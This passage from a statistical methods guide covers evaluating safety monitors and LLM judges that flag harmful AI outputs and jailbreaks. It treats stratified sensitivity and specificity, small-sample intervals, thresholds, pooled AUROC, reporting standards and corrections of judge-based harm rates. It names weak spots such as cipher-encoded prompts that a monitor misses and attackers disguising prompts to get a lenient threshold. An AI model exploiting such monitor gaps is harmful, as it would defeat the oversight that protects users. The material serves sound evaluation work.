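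| Stratum | Cases | Caught | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Non-cases | Flagged | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 200 | 188 | 94% (90–97) | 400 | 12 | 97% (95–98) |
| Role-play | 120 | 102 | 85% (78–90) | 300 | 45 | 85% (81–89) |
| Encoded text | 20 | 18 | 90% (70–97) | 50 | 1 | 98% (90–100) |
| Long conversations | 30 | 30 | 100% (89–100) | 100 | 8 | 92% (85–96) |
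| All | 370 | 338 | 91% (88–94) | 850 | 66 | 92% (90–94) |

The threshold and how it was set belong beside the table. If evaluators choose the threshold that performs best on the test data, the results will probably be too optimistic, especially in small studies, as Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) warn in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*.

The report should also count the items in each stratum for which the monitor gave no usable verdict. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-point checklists. The judge's output was unusable for 30 answers, which all came from three of the 15 questions. For two of those questions, no answer received a usable mark. If each question had been a stratum, two strata would have had no results.

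Zhu's results also show why a report needs both error rates. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of checklist points, and nearly all of these errors were false acceptances. It accepted 10.4% of the points absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

A reliability coefficient can't replace these error rates. Zhu calculated a common one, KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. It was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct verdicts, so it didn't reflect the judge's errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

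### What small strata can support

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For an observed share p of n items, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails for small groups with high sensitivity. For 18 cases caught out of 20, it runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the monitor could be missing anywhere from 3% to 30% of the cases in encoded text.

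The monitor had no misses in the 30 long conversations, but 30 cases are too few to show that misses are rare. If the true miss rate were 9.5%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no misses in 30 cases. As a rule of thumb, no misses in n cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3/n.

Comparing strata takes more cases than many evaluations have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities s₁ and s₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each stratum needs about

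n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

cases. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 200 cases in each stratum, and telling 90% from 85% takes nearly 700. With 50 cases in each, the evaluator could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 90% against 67%.

These calculations assume independent cases. Fifty rewrites of one harmful request contain less information than fifty different requests, because a monitor that misses one rewrite will probably miss others. Zhu's 1,800 checklist verdicts came from only 13 questions. Treating the verdicts as independent would give an interval of 3.8% to 5.8% for the judge's error rate. Allowing for the grouping by question gives 2.6% to 6.9%, about twice as wide. Zhu calculated the wider interval by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculating the error rate each time. Someone evaluating a monitor can resample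 whole requests in the same way.

### Testing for differences

Checking whether two strata's intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a real difference. The intervals for direct requests and role-play meet at a sensitivity of about 90%, but their sensitivities differ by 9 points (95% interval about 2 to 16 points, p-value about 0.01).

With more than two strata, it's better to start with one test of whether sensitivity differs between any of them. A chi-squared test compares the number of misses in each stratum with the number expected if every stratum had the same miss rate. For the four strata in the table, it also gives a p-value of about 0.01. Some of the expected numbers are small, so an exact or permutation version would be safer.

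Testing each stratum separately produces chance findings. If 20 strata all have the same true sensitivity and the evaluator runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will find a difference that doesn't exist. Picking out the best and worst strata by eye is no safer. If the monitor's true sensitivity is 90% in all 20 strata and each contains 20 cases, there is a 93% chance that at least one stratum will have an observed sensitivity of 100% and a 59% chance that at least one will have 75% or lower.

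OpenAI's safety report on its new models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), compares how often two models would produce several kinds of disallowed content, using a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for multiple comparisons. OpenAI found two significant changes, an increase in sexual content and a decrease in disallowed mental health replies. With ten categories and no real changes, that threshold would produce about one significant result on average. Either finding could be real, but a new sample would be a better test than the same data.

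Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing the groups and comparisons before they see the results. Cohen and colleagues consider analyses planned this way more credible than those devised afterwards. Unplanned findings can still be worth reporting if the report labels them as unplanned.

### Estimating small strata with regression and partial pooling

Strata multiply quickly when cases differ in several ways at once. Ten attack types and five styles make 50 combinations, and many may contain only a few cases. Logistic regression can estimate them by using information from the other combinations:

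log-odds(case is flagged) = constant + attack effect + style effect

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful replies written as lists and 90% of those written as stories when the request is plain, and 85% of those written as lists when the request is a role-play attack. The odds of detection are 19, 9 and 5.67. If switching from lists to stories multiplies the odds by the same factor for both kinds of request, the odds for role-play replies written as stories are 5.67 × 9/19 = 2.68, or a sensitivity of 73%.

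This prediction is reliable only if the effects combine in this way. If the monitor caught 4 of 10 harmful replies in the last group, that assumption would be doubtful, because a monitor with a true sensitivity of 73% would catch 4 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The regression would then need an interaction term, which is a separate adjustment for that combination. Kang and colleagues' guardrail results included an interaction between attacks and types of harm.

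A single regression can cover sensitivity and specificity if it includes both cases and non-cases:

log-odds(item is flagged) = a + b × case + c × story + d × case × story

Here "case" is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case, and "story" is 1 for a story and 0 for any other style. Writing the text as a story changes the log-odds by c for non-cases and by c + d for cases. If d is zero, the log-odds change by the same amount for both groups, much as they would with a different threshold. If d is negative, the monitor is also worse at telling cases from non-cases in stories than in other styles.

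Elie and Coste (2008) used this form of regression in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. They studied the cervical smear test in 1,781 women, 355 of whom had abnormal growths or cancer according to the reference standard. When analysed separately, smoking, European origin and education each seemed to affect the test's accuracy. In a regression that included several factors together, only age, the study setting and infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) had independent effects. Similarly, an output style could seem hard for a monitor only because it is common in one difficult attack. Elie and Coste prefer regression to separate analyses of small groups, but they note that tests for interactions have little statistical power. A non-significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that no interaction exists.

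Partial pooling is another way to handle small strata. It moves each stratum's estimate towards the average, and moves small strata the most. A simple version is

estimated sensitivity = (caught + k × m) / (cases + k)

where m is the average sensitivity across strata and k controls how strongly the estimates move towards it. The evaluator estimates k from how much the strata differ beyond what chance would produce, so k is small if they differ a lot.

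Suppose m is 90% and k is 20. If the monitor catches 6 of 10 cases in one stratum and 120 of 200 in another, its raw sensitivity is 60% in both. The estimated sensitivity is (6 + 18)/30 = 80% for the first stratum and (120 + 18)/220 = 63% for the second, because the larger stratum provides much stronger evidence of a real weakness. Partial pooling can also use a regression's prediction as m. For the role-play stories, the observed sensitivity is 40% and the regression predicts 73%, so the estimate is (4 + 14.6)/30 = 62%. Researchers apply the same idea to whole studies, where it is called random effects.

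Partial pooling usually makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can conceal a serious failure in an unusual stratum. If the monitor can't decode a certain cipher, the average of the other strata is a poor guide to its sensitivity on that cipher. The report should therefore show the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

### One threshold or several

As the storytelling results suggested, one threshold can give different error rates in different groups if the monitor scores some groups lower overall. Suppose that in each group, scores for cases and for non-cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and cases score three points higher on average. In one group, a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 5% has a sensitivity of 91%. If every score in a second group is one point lower, the same threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.4% and a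 sensitivity of 64%, though the monitor ranks cases above non-cases equally well in both groups. Lowering the threshold by one point for the second group would restore the original error rates.

Changing the threshold for a group helps less when the monitor also ranks that group's items less accurately. In the table at the start of this section, the monitor flags 3% of harmless direct requests and 15% of harmless role-play. If the scores for harmful and harmless role-play follow normal curves of equal width, lowering the false positive rate on role-play to 3% would reduce sensitivity from 85% to about 58%. Raising sensitivity to 94%, to match direct requests, would double the false positive rate to about 30%.

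To catch the most harmful items for a given number of false alarms, an operator should set each group's threshold so that an item exactly at the threshold is equally likely to be harmful in every group. Groups where harm is rare will then usually have a higher threshold and lower sensitivity, so error rates will differ between groups. An operator might still prefer equal false positive rates across languages, for example, so that speakers of one language aren't wrongly blocked more often than others.

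Each additional threshold also needs its own data. With 50 harmless items in a stratum, a threshold meant to flag 1% of them depends almost entirely on the single highest score. The system must also recognise which stratum applies, and an attacker may be able to disguise a prompt so that it gets the most lenient threshold. Separate settings for each watched model are easier to apply, because the operator knows which model is running. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6's internal activity separately for each model, since activity patterns differ between models.

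Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that a monitor trained to score severity can be used with any threshold, while one trained to give yes-or-no verdicts needs retraining whenever the threshold changes.

### How a pooled AUROC misleads

Pooling strata can greatly distort the AUROC. In an extreme example, a test set combines two sources, and the monitor gives every item from the same source the same score.

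| Source | Cases | Non-cases | Score of every item | AUROC within source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pooled | 100 | 100 | | 0.90 |

The monitor's score depends only on the source, so it can't tell cases from non-cases within either source. But the pooled AUROC compares each of the 100 cases with each of the 100 non-cases. In 8,100 of these 10,000 pairs, a case from A scores higher than a non-case from B. In 100 pairs, a case from B scores lower than a non-case from A. The other 1,800 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90.

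Pooling can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose sources A and B contribute equal numbers of cases and equal numbers of non-cases. In A, cases score 0.8 and non-cases 0.6, while in B, cases score 0.4 and non-cases 0.2. The AUROC is 1 within each source but 0.75 when they are pooled, because every case from B scores lower than every non-case from A. This loss is real for an operator who must use one threshold, but a separate threshold for each source would remove it.

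A report should therefore give the AUROC within each stratum, as Quan and colleagues do for the sources in *RH-Detect*. An average of these figures, weighted by a stated mix of cases, summarises how well the monitor ranks cases within strata without crediting it for recognising the source.

### When a difference matters to a decision

A difference in sensitivity may be real without changing what anyone should do about a flag. Elie and Coste propose comparing likelihood ratios. The positive ratio, as before, is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and the negative one is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Multiplying the odds that an item is a case by the relevant ratio gives the odds after the result is known:

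odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

Elie and Coste use "spectrum bias" only for spectrum effects that also change the likelihood ratios, because the overall ratios would then give the wrong probability of disease for some groups.

With the groups in the smear study combined, sensitivity is about 89%, specificity is about 90% and the positive likelihood ratio is about 8.8. The last two columns of the table below show the probability of disease after a positive smear, calculated first with the group's own likelihood ratio and then with the combined one.

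| Group | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Probability, own ratio | Probability, overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV positive | 53% | 95% | 76% | 4.0 | 82% | 91% |
| HPV negative | 6% | 64% | 93% | 9.3 | 37% | 35% |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 79% | 93% |
| Routine screening | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 41% | 33% |

Sensitivity was much lower in HPV-negative women than overall. Their probability of disease after a positive smear is almost the same whether the doctor uses the group's positive likelihood ratio or the overall one. But their negative likelihood ratio was 0.38, compared with about 0.13 overall, so their probability of disease after a negative smear is 2.3%, not the 0.8% that the overall ratio suggests. The positive and negative ratios therefore both need checking.

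The effect of the clinic seems to come partly from what the readers knew about the women. When pathologists read the smears without the women's clinical history, the clinic no longer had an independent effect on the likelihood ratios. Age had an independent effect only in these blind readings, so the way a test is read can change which patient characteristics affect its likelihood ratios.

For the invented monitor, the positive likelihood ratio is 31 for direct requests and 5.7 for role-play, though the sensitivities differ by only 9 percentage points. If 1% of prompts in each group are harmful, a flagged direct request has a 24% chance of being harmful and a flagged role-play prompt has a 5% chance. Using the overall ratio would give 11% for both. An operator might reasonably block flagged direct requests and send flagged role-play prompts to a cheaper review.

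Two monitors can have the same positive likelihood ratio even though one misses far more harm. The ratio is 10 for a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and also for one with 45% sensitivity and 95.5% specificity. A flag from either monitor multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 10, but the first monitor misses 10% of harmful items and the second misses 55%. Likelihood ratios are useful for deciding what to do about a single item, but assessing the total harm that gets through still requires the sensitivity for each group.

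### What STARD and STARD-AI ask for

Medicine has a standard checklist for reports of this kind. STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, appeared in 2003, and its 2015 version has 30 items. Several apply directly to monitors:

- how the authors set the threshold, and whether they did so in advance
- how they handled unclear and missing results
- the planned sample size and the reason for it
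- how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and what other conditions the remaining patients had
- a table of test results against the reference standard
- estimates of accuracy with their intervals

Cohen and colleagues recommend that the results table include the actual counts, because authors often miscalculate sensitivity and specificity. One of their examples is a study of whether pain when driving over speed bumps indicates appendicitis, in which 33 of 34 patients with appendicitis and 21 of 30 without it had the pain. From these counts, a reader can calculate that the sensitivity is 97% and the specificity only 30%.

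Under STARD, authors should describe any analysis of how accuracy varied and say whether they had planned it, but they do not have to report accuracy figures for each subgroup. The stratified table recommended here therefore goes beyond STARD's minimum.

In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version of STARD for AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 40 items, 14 of them new, according to *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*. The new items cover who labelled the data and how experienced they were, whether the dataset matches the population the test is meant for, and how an external test set differs from the training data. Another covers the details of any analysis of errors, bias and fairness, but it applies only if the study included one.

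A checklist doesn't guarantee a complete report. In the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist submitted with one study, the spaces for sample size and for error and bias analysis are blank.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI reports the sensitivity of GPT-5.6's misuse monitoring system by domain, under the name "recall":

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
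|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

Reporting the two domains separately is useful because an average would hide a 14-point gap. If "overall" means that the system flagged either the prompt or the reply, checking prompts adds less than one point to sensitivity in cybersecurity. The two checks would together catch about 95% of cases if their misses were independent, so they must mostly miss the same ones.

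The card gives no counts, intervals, specificity or threshold with these figures. The 95% interval for the overall cybersecurity figure would be 72% to 87% if it came from 100 cases and 78% to 83% if it came from 1,000. Specificity matters too, because OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards can inconvenience harmless users. The test set mixed difficult examples from real traffic, conversations found by investigators and synthetic examples. These would be natural groups to report separately, but the card does not give their proportions or separate results.

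The figures are also not broken down by attack. In every round of testing, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked across many cybersecurity requests. OpenAI worked to fix those specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A sensitivity of 80.6% on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how much the monitor would catch from a determined attacker.

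OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to the medical standard in its tests of the model itself. It gives 95% intervals for the model's refusal rate on jailbreak prompts in each category, such as 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4) in cybersecurity and 97.3% (95.6 to 98.7) in high-risk biology. It also includes an external test by SecureBio that covers both kinds of error. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. The refusal rate alone would not show that the newer system also blocks more harmless requests. These results measure the model and its safeguards together, so they don't give the monitor's own sensitivity.

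Pooled scores are less informative than results for each group. OpenAI's October 2025 *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* has a table that gives each model one F1 score per public dataset. The larger and smaller versions of gpt-oss-safeguard both score 82.9% on one dataset, but they may still make different kinds of error. Among benchmark operators, Timm and colleagues disclose more about the judge behind their *AI Security Leaderboard*, including its false positive rate and its miss rates by domain on human-labelled replies.

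## Reweighting to the traffic a monitor will face

A test set rarely contains attacks in the proportions that occur in use. Evaluators who have measured sensitivity in each stratum can recalculate overall sensitivity for the proportions they expect. If they have also measured specificity, they can correct a reported harm rate or attack success rate for the monitor's errors.

### Standardising sensitivity to an expected mix

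The monitor in the earlier example catches 95% of cases in stratum A, 80% in B and 60% in C. Suppose its evaluators labelled 200 cases and expect a quite different mix of strata in use.

| Stratum | Cases labelled | Caught | Sensitivity | Share of test cases | Expected share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 133 | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| B | 40 | 32 | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10% | 50% |

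The monitor caught 177 of the 200 cases, or 88.5%. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the stratum sensitivities, so the evaluators can replace the test shares with the expected ones, which gives 0.2 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 73%. Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation.

The new figure is much less certain than the old one. If nₖ is the number of labelled cases in stratum k, the variance of the weighted average is

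variance = w₁²s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + w₂²s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ + … + wₖ²sₖ(1 − sₖ)/nₖ

and the standard error is its square root. With the test shares as weights, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. With the expected shares it is 5.8, which gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 84%. Stratum C contributes almost 90% of the variance, because 20 cases carry half the weight. For this purpose, the 200 labels are worth about as much as 58 cases drawn at random from the expected traffic.

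If evaluators know the expected mix before they start labelling, they can estimate sensitivity much more precisely with the same number of labels. The variance is smallest when the number of cases in each stratum is proportional to w√(s(1 − s)), so strata that are common in use or have sensitivity near 50% get more cases.

| How the 200 cases are divided | A | B | C | Standard error of the 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
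| As in the test set | 140 | 40 | 20 | 5.8 points |
| Equally | 67 | 67 | 66 | 3.4 points |
| By expected share in use | 40 | 60 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| To minimise the variance | 21 | 59 | 120 | 2.9 points |

The best way to divide the sample among strata depends on their sensitivities, which have to be guessed, perhaps from a small pilot. Dividing it in proportion to each stratum's expected share of traffic avoids this and is nearly as good here. Equal division is safer when the traffic mix is uncertain or when each stratum's own sensitivity matters.

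The formula also gives a variance of zero to any stratum with no misses. This is misleading in small strata, because a monitor that catches 20 attacks out of 20 may still miss others. A simple remedy is to add one catch and one miss to each stratum before calculating its variance.

### What the reweighted figure assumes

The standard error covers only sampling error in the cases the evaluators labeled. It doesn't cover a change in sensitivity within a stratum. If in deployment the monitor catches 45% of stratum C attacks instead of 60%, overall sensitivity is 65.5%, and labeling more cases from the original evaluation would not reveal the drop.

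The test must include every stratum that occurs in use. Suppose a new kind of attack makes up 10% of harmful items and the evaluators have no examples of it. The other 90% contribute 0.9 × 73% = 65.7% to overall sensitivity, and the new kind adds between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the evaluators can only say that overall sensitivity is between 65.7% and 75.7%.

Finally, the evaluators must know the mix. Moving 10 points of weight from A to C lowers the result by 3.5 points. If the shares come from a random sample of M harmful items, they add a further variance of

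[w₁(s₁ − S)² + w₂(s₂ − S)² + … + wₖ(sₖ − S)²] / M

where S is the reweighted sensitivity. With 100 such items, this raises the standard error of the best division from 2.9 to 3.2 points. The uncertainty is often larger in practice because no random sample exists and the shares are a judgement. It is then better to publish the stratum sensitivities, so that readers can apply their own weights.

The weights for sensitivity are shares of harmful items, which can be very different from shares of traffic. For example, role-play might make up 5% of all prompts but 40% of the harmful ones. The weights for specificity are shares of harmless items.

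### Why flagged traffic misleads about the mix

The log of flagged items gives a biased estimate of the mix because it contains too many of the attacks that the monitor catches well. Of 1,000 cases in the expected mix, the monitor would flag 190 from A, 240 from B and 300 from C. Even after removing the false alarms, an operator relying on the log would conclude that C makes up 41% of harmful items, when it makes up 50%. Using the log's shares as weights would give a sensitivity of 75.7% instead of 73%.

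That error is small because the monitor catches a substantial fraction of every stratum. Suppose instead that half of all harmful prompts are in a cipher, and the monitor catches 2% of those and 90% of the rest. Its true sensitivity is 46%, but cipher prompts would make up only 2% of the harmful items in the log, so weighting by the log would give an estimate of 88%.

In principle, dividing the number of flagged cases in each stratum by the monitor's sensitivity for that stratum corrects the distortion. If 1,000 cases were split evenly between plain text and cipher, the log would contain about 450 plain cases and 10 in cipher, and 450/0.9 and 10/0.02 are both 500. But the monitor could easily catch 7 or 13 cipher prompts by chance instead of 10, which would change the estimated number of cipher prompts to 350 or 650. If it caught none, the log would not show that there were any. People may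 also resend blocked prompts, so one persistent person can fill the log with near copies.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged traffic avoids these problems, though it takes many labels when harm is rare. User complaints, incident reports and attacks by hired testers can reveal strata that are missing from the log, but they are no more reliable than the log for estimating how common each stratum is.

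### Correcting a reported rate

A judge's raw flag rate can be almost entirely error. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored the same kinds of attack with several evaluation procedures. Attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data had a mean success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions, so at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

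The standard correction is the formula for the true rate given earlier for attack success. Epidemiologists know it as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Written with specificity and Youden's J, it is

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Suppose that 2% of outputs are harmful and the monitor has a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 98%. It flags 0.02 × 73% + 0.98 × 2% = 3.42% of outputs, and the formula recovers the 2% harm rate from that figure. The table shows the formula's estimate when one of the assumed error rates is wrong, both for this harm rate and for an attack that succeeds 60% of the time.

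| | True rate 2% | True rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both error rates correct | 2.00% | 60.0% |
| Sensitivity assumed 88.5%, really 73% | 1.64% | 49.2% |
| Specificity assumed 98%, really 97% | 3.38% | 60.6% |

When harm is rare, an error of one point in specificity distorts the estimated harm rate far more than an error of 15.5 points in sensitivity, because nearly all the items are harmless and can set off false alarms. An evaluator correcting a harm rate in ordinary traffic should therefore worry most about the mix of harmless items. Sensitivity matters more when an attack often succeeds, so an evaluator correcting an attack success rate should usually worry most about the mix of harmful items.

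The uncertainty of the corrected rate has three sources. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance, which in the terms used here is

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

where f is the flag rate among n outputs, r the corrected rate, c the specificity measured on m₀ harmless items and s the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful ones. If the sensitivity is itself a reweighted figure, its own variance replaces s(1 − s)/m₁.

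In the 2% example, suppose the flag rate comes from 100,000 outputs, the specificity from 500 harmless items and the sensitivity from 200 harmful ones. The standard error of the 2% estimate is then 0.87 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.7%. Uncertainty in the specificity accounts for 98% of the variance. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take nearly 15,000 labelled harmless items.

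Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample and then using a simple rule to divide the remaining labels between harmless and harmful items. The rule assumes that the judge is nearly perfect. For this monitor, it gives about 8 harmless items per harmful one, whereas minimising the variance formula directly gives about 15.

Evaluators can also obtain the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points made by different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The researchers repeated three steps 10,000 times: they resampled the papers under review, drew new values for the two error rates from their sampling distributions, and applied the correction. The spread of the results reflects both the choice of papers and the uncertainty in the judge's error rates,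 but it can't reflect a change in those rates. The 164 labelled pairs included none in which both reviewers were human, and the researchers acknowledge that applying the error rates to such pairs is an untested assumption.

A correction can also produce a negative rate whenever the flag rate is lower than the assumed false positive rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Replacing a negative result with zero hides a sign that the estimated error rates are too imprecise or don't fit the traffic.

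A flag rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of failure in an agent that handles transactions. It argues that a 0% flag rate from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true failure rate. However, a limit can be calculated if the judge's sensitivity is known. With a sensitivity of 20% for individual conversation turns, no flags in 10,000 turns would limit the true rate to about 0.15%. The paper's figure can't be used in this calculation because it is the share of failure patterns the judge caught, not the share of failing turns.

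### When error rates carry over to new data

Evaluators usually estimate the error rates on a calibration set, which contains items labeled by both humans and the monitor, and then apply them to other data. Lee and colleagues prove that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the share of positive items changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on the true label. In their simulation, half of the test answers were correct, while the share in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. The correction stayed unbiased throughout, but three other ways of using the calibration set did not.

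Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, confirmed this on real comparisons between chatbot replies. They varied the share of positive items in the calibration set from 30% to 70% while the test set stayed at about 51%. The average error of the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 points, while their own method was off by up to 14 points. But their method uses the judge's full score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and when the two sets matched, its intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's.

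The spectrum effect violates the condition that errors depend only on the true label. When prevalence changes, the kinds of harmful and harmless items usually change too. Lee and colleagues recognise that length or style could affect the judge, and suggest correcting each stratum separately before combining the results.

The invented prompt monitor from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Suppose 90% of its traffic is direct requests, 1% of them harmful, and the other 10% is role-play, 10% of it harmful.

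| | Direct requests | Role-play | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Sensitivity in the test set | 94% | 85% | 91% |
| Specificity in the test set | 97% | 85% | 92% |
| Flag rate in use | 3.9% | 22% | 5.7% |
| Corrected rate | 1% | 10% | −2.7% |

Correcting each stratum with its own error rates and weighting by traffic gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, which is right. Correcting all the traffic at once with the test set's overall error rates gives an impossible −2.7%. The test set contained a much larger proportion of harmless role-play than this traffic does, so its overall false positive rate is too high here.

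A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. On biology questions, Mistral Large as the judge had a J of 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen.

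Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen, as someone might if they had labels for an existing model but not for its challenger. When two models share error rates, the correction divides the difference in their flag rates by J, so the 12.7-point deficit grew to 33 points. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, which would have looked like strong evidence that Gemma was less accurate.

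Fiedler also gives a formula for the error that borrowed error rates cause:

error = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / borrowed J

Here a change is the real value for the new data minus the borrowed value. The formula reproduces the errors in the table of assumed and real rates above. A poor judge is dangerous because a small J magnifies any mismatch between the borrowed and real values.

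Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the result was still uncertain. The estimated difference in biology was close to zero, with an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A judge with a J of 0.094 provides too little information for this correction to be useful.

New versions of an agent cause the same difficulty. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) examined 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 software problems, using automated tests to determine whether each solution worked. Correcting the judge's results for the new version with its error rates on the old version increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li also found that judges accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents, even on the same problems, so a judge used to detect failed solutions becomes less sensitive as agents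 improve.

Li's analysis shows why correcting a judge's verdicts can give a less accurate result than leaving them uncorrected. Suppose a judge has a J of 0.5, the new version is truly 2 points better, and the judge's changed error rates add 3 points to its apparent success. The raw verdicts show a difference of 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4 points. Dividing by 0.5 restores the real difference to 2 points but also doubles the false difference to 6, for a total of 8. Successive versions tend to be close in quality, so the false difference can easily be larger than the real one.

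### Combining a random sample with the monitor's verdicts

If humans can label a random sample of the current traffic, there is no need to borrow error rates. Prediction-powered inference uses the monitor's verdicts on all the traffic and the labelled sample to correct their average error:

estimate = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in the sample − harm rate in the sample)

Suppose the monitor flags 3.42% of a very large body of traffic. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, it flags 40 and humans find 23 harmful. The sample suggests that the flag rate is 1.7 points higher than the harmful rate, so the estimated harmful rate is 3.42% − 1.7% = 1.72%.

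A tuned version starts from the human labels and uses the monitor only for a partial adjustment:

estimate = harm rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the monitor, and with λ = 1 it is the plain version. When there is far more unlabelled than labelled traffic, the best λ is about r(1 − r)J / [f(1 − f)], where r is the true rate and f is the flag rate. For the monitor with 73% sensitivity and 98% specificity at a harm rate of 2%, that is 0.42. The sample above contained slightly too many flagged outputs, so it probably contained slightly too many harmful ones too, and the correction lowers the estimate to 2.3% + 0.42 × (3.42% − 4%) = 2.06%. As J approaches zero, so does λ, so a useless monitor does not make the estimate worse.

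Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. For the same monitor and harm rate, 1,000 random labels and unlimited verdicts, their formulas give these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 1,000 labels | 0.68 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.50 points |
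| Human labels alone | 0.44 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.37 points |

Two of the three methods that use the monitor are worse than ignoring it. The tuned version makes the 1,000 labels as informative as about 1,430, a useful but modest gain. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan-Gladen correction. Their formula implies that when half the items are positive, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above 85% to beat the same number of human labels. At a harm rate of 2%, both would have to exceed 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough.

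Chen and colleagues tested the tuned method on real preferences between chatbots, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Its 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The gain may be smaller when comparing two versions of an agent, because the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge adds less. In Li's study, adding the judge to human labels on 80 tasks narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%.

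All this depends on the sample being random. If humans labelled some kinds of output more often than others, evaluators must weight the labels to compensate. They also can't rely on a calibration set from last year or from another model, because its harm rate and average error may differ. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with a separate random sample for each model, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8.

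### Testing whether a calibration transfers

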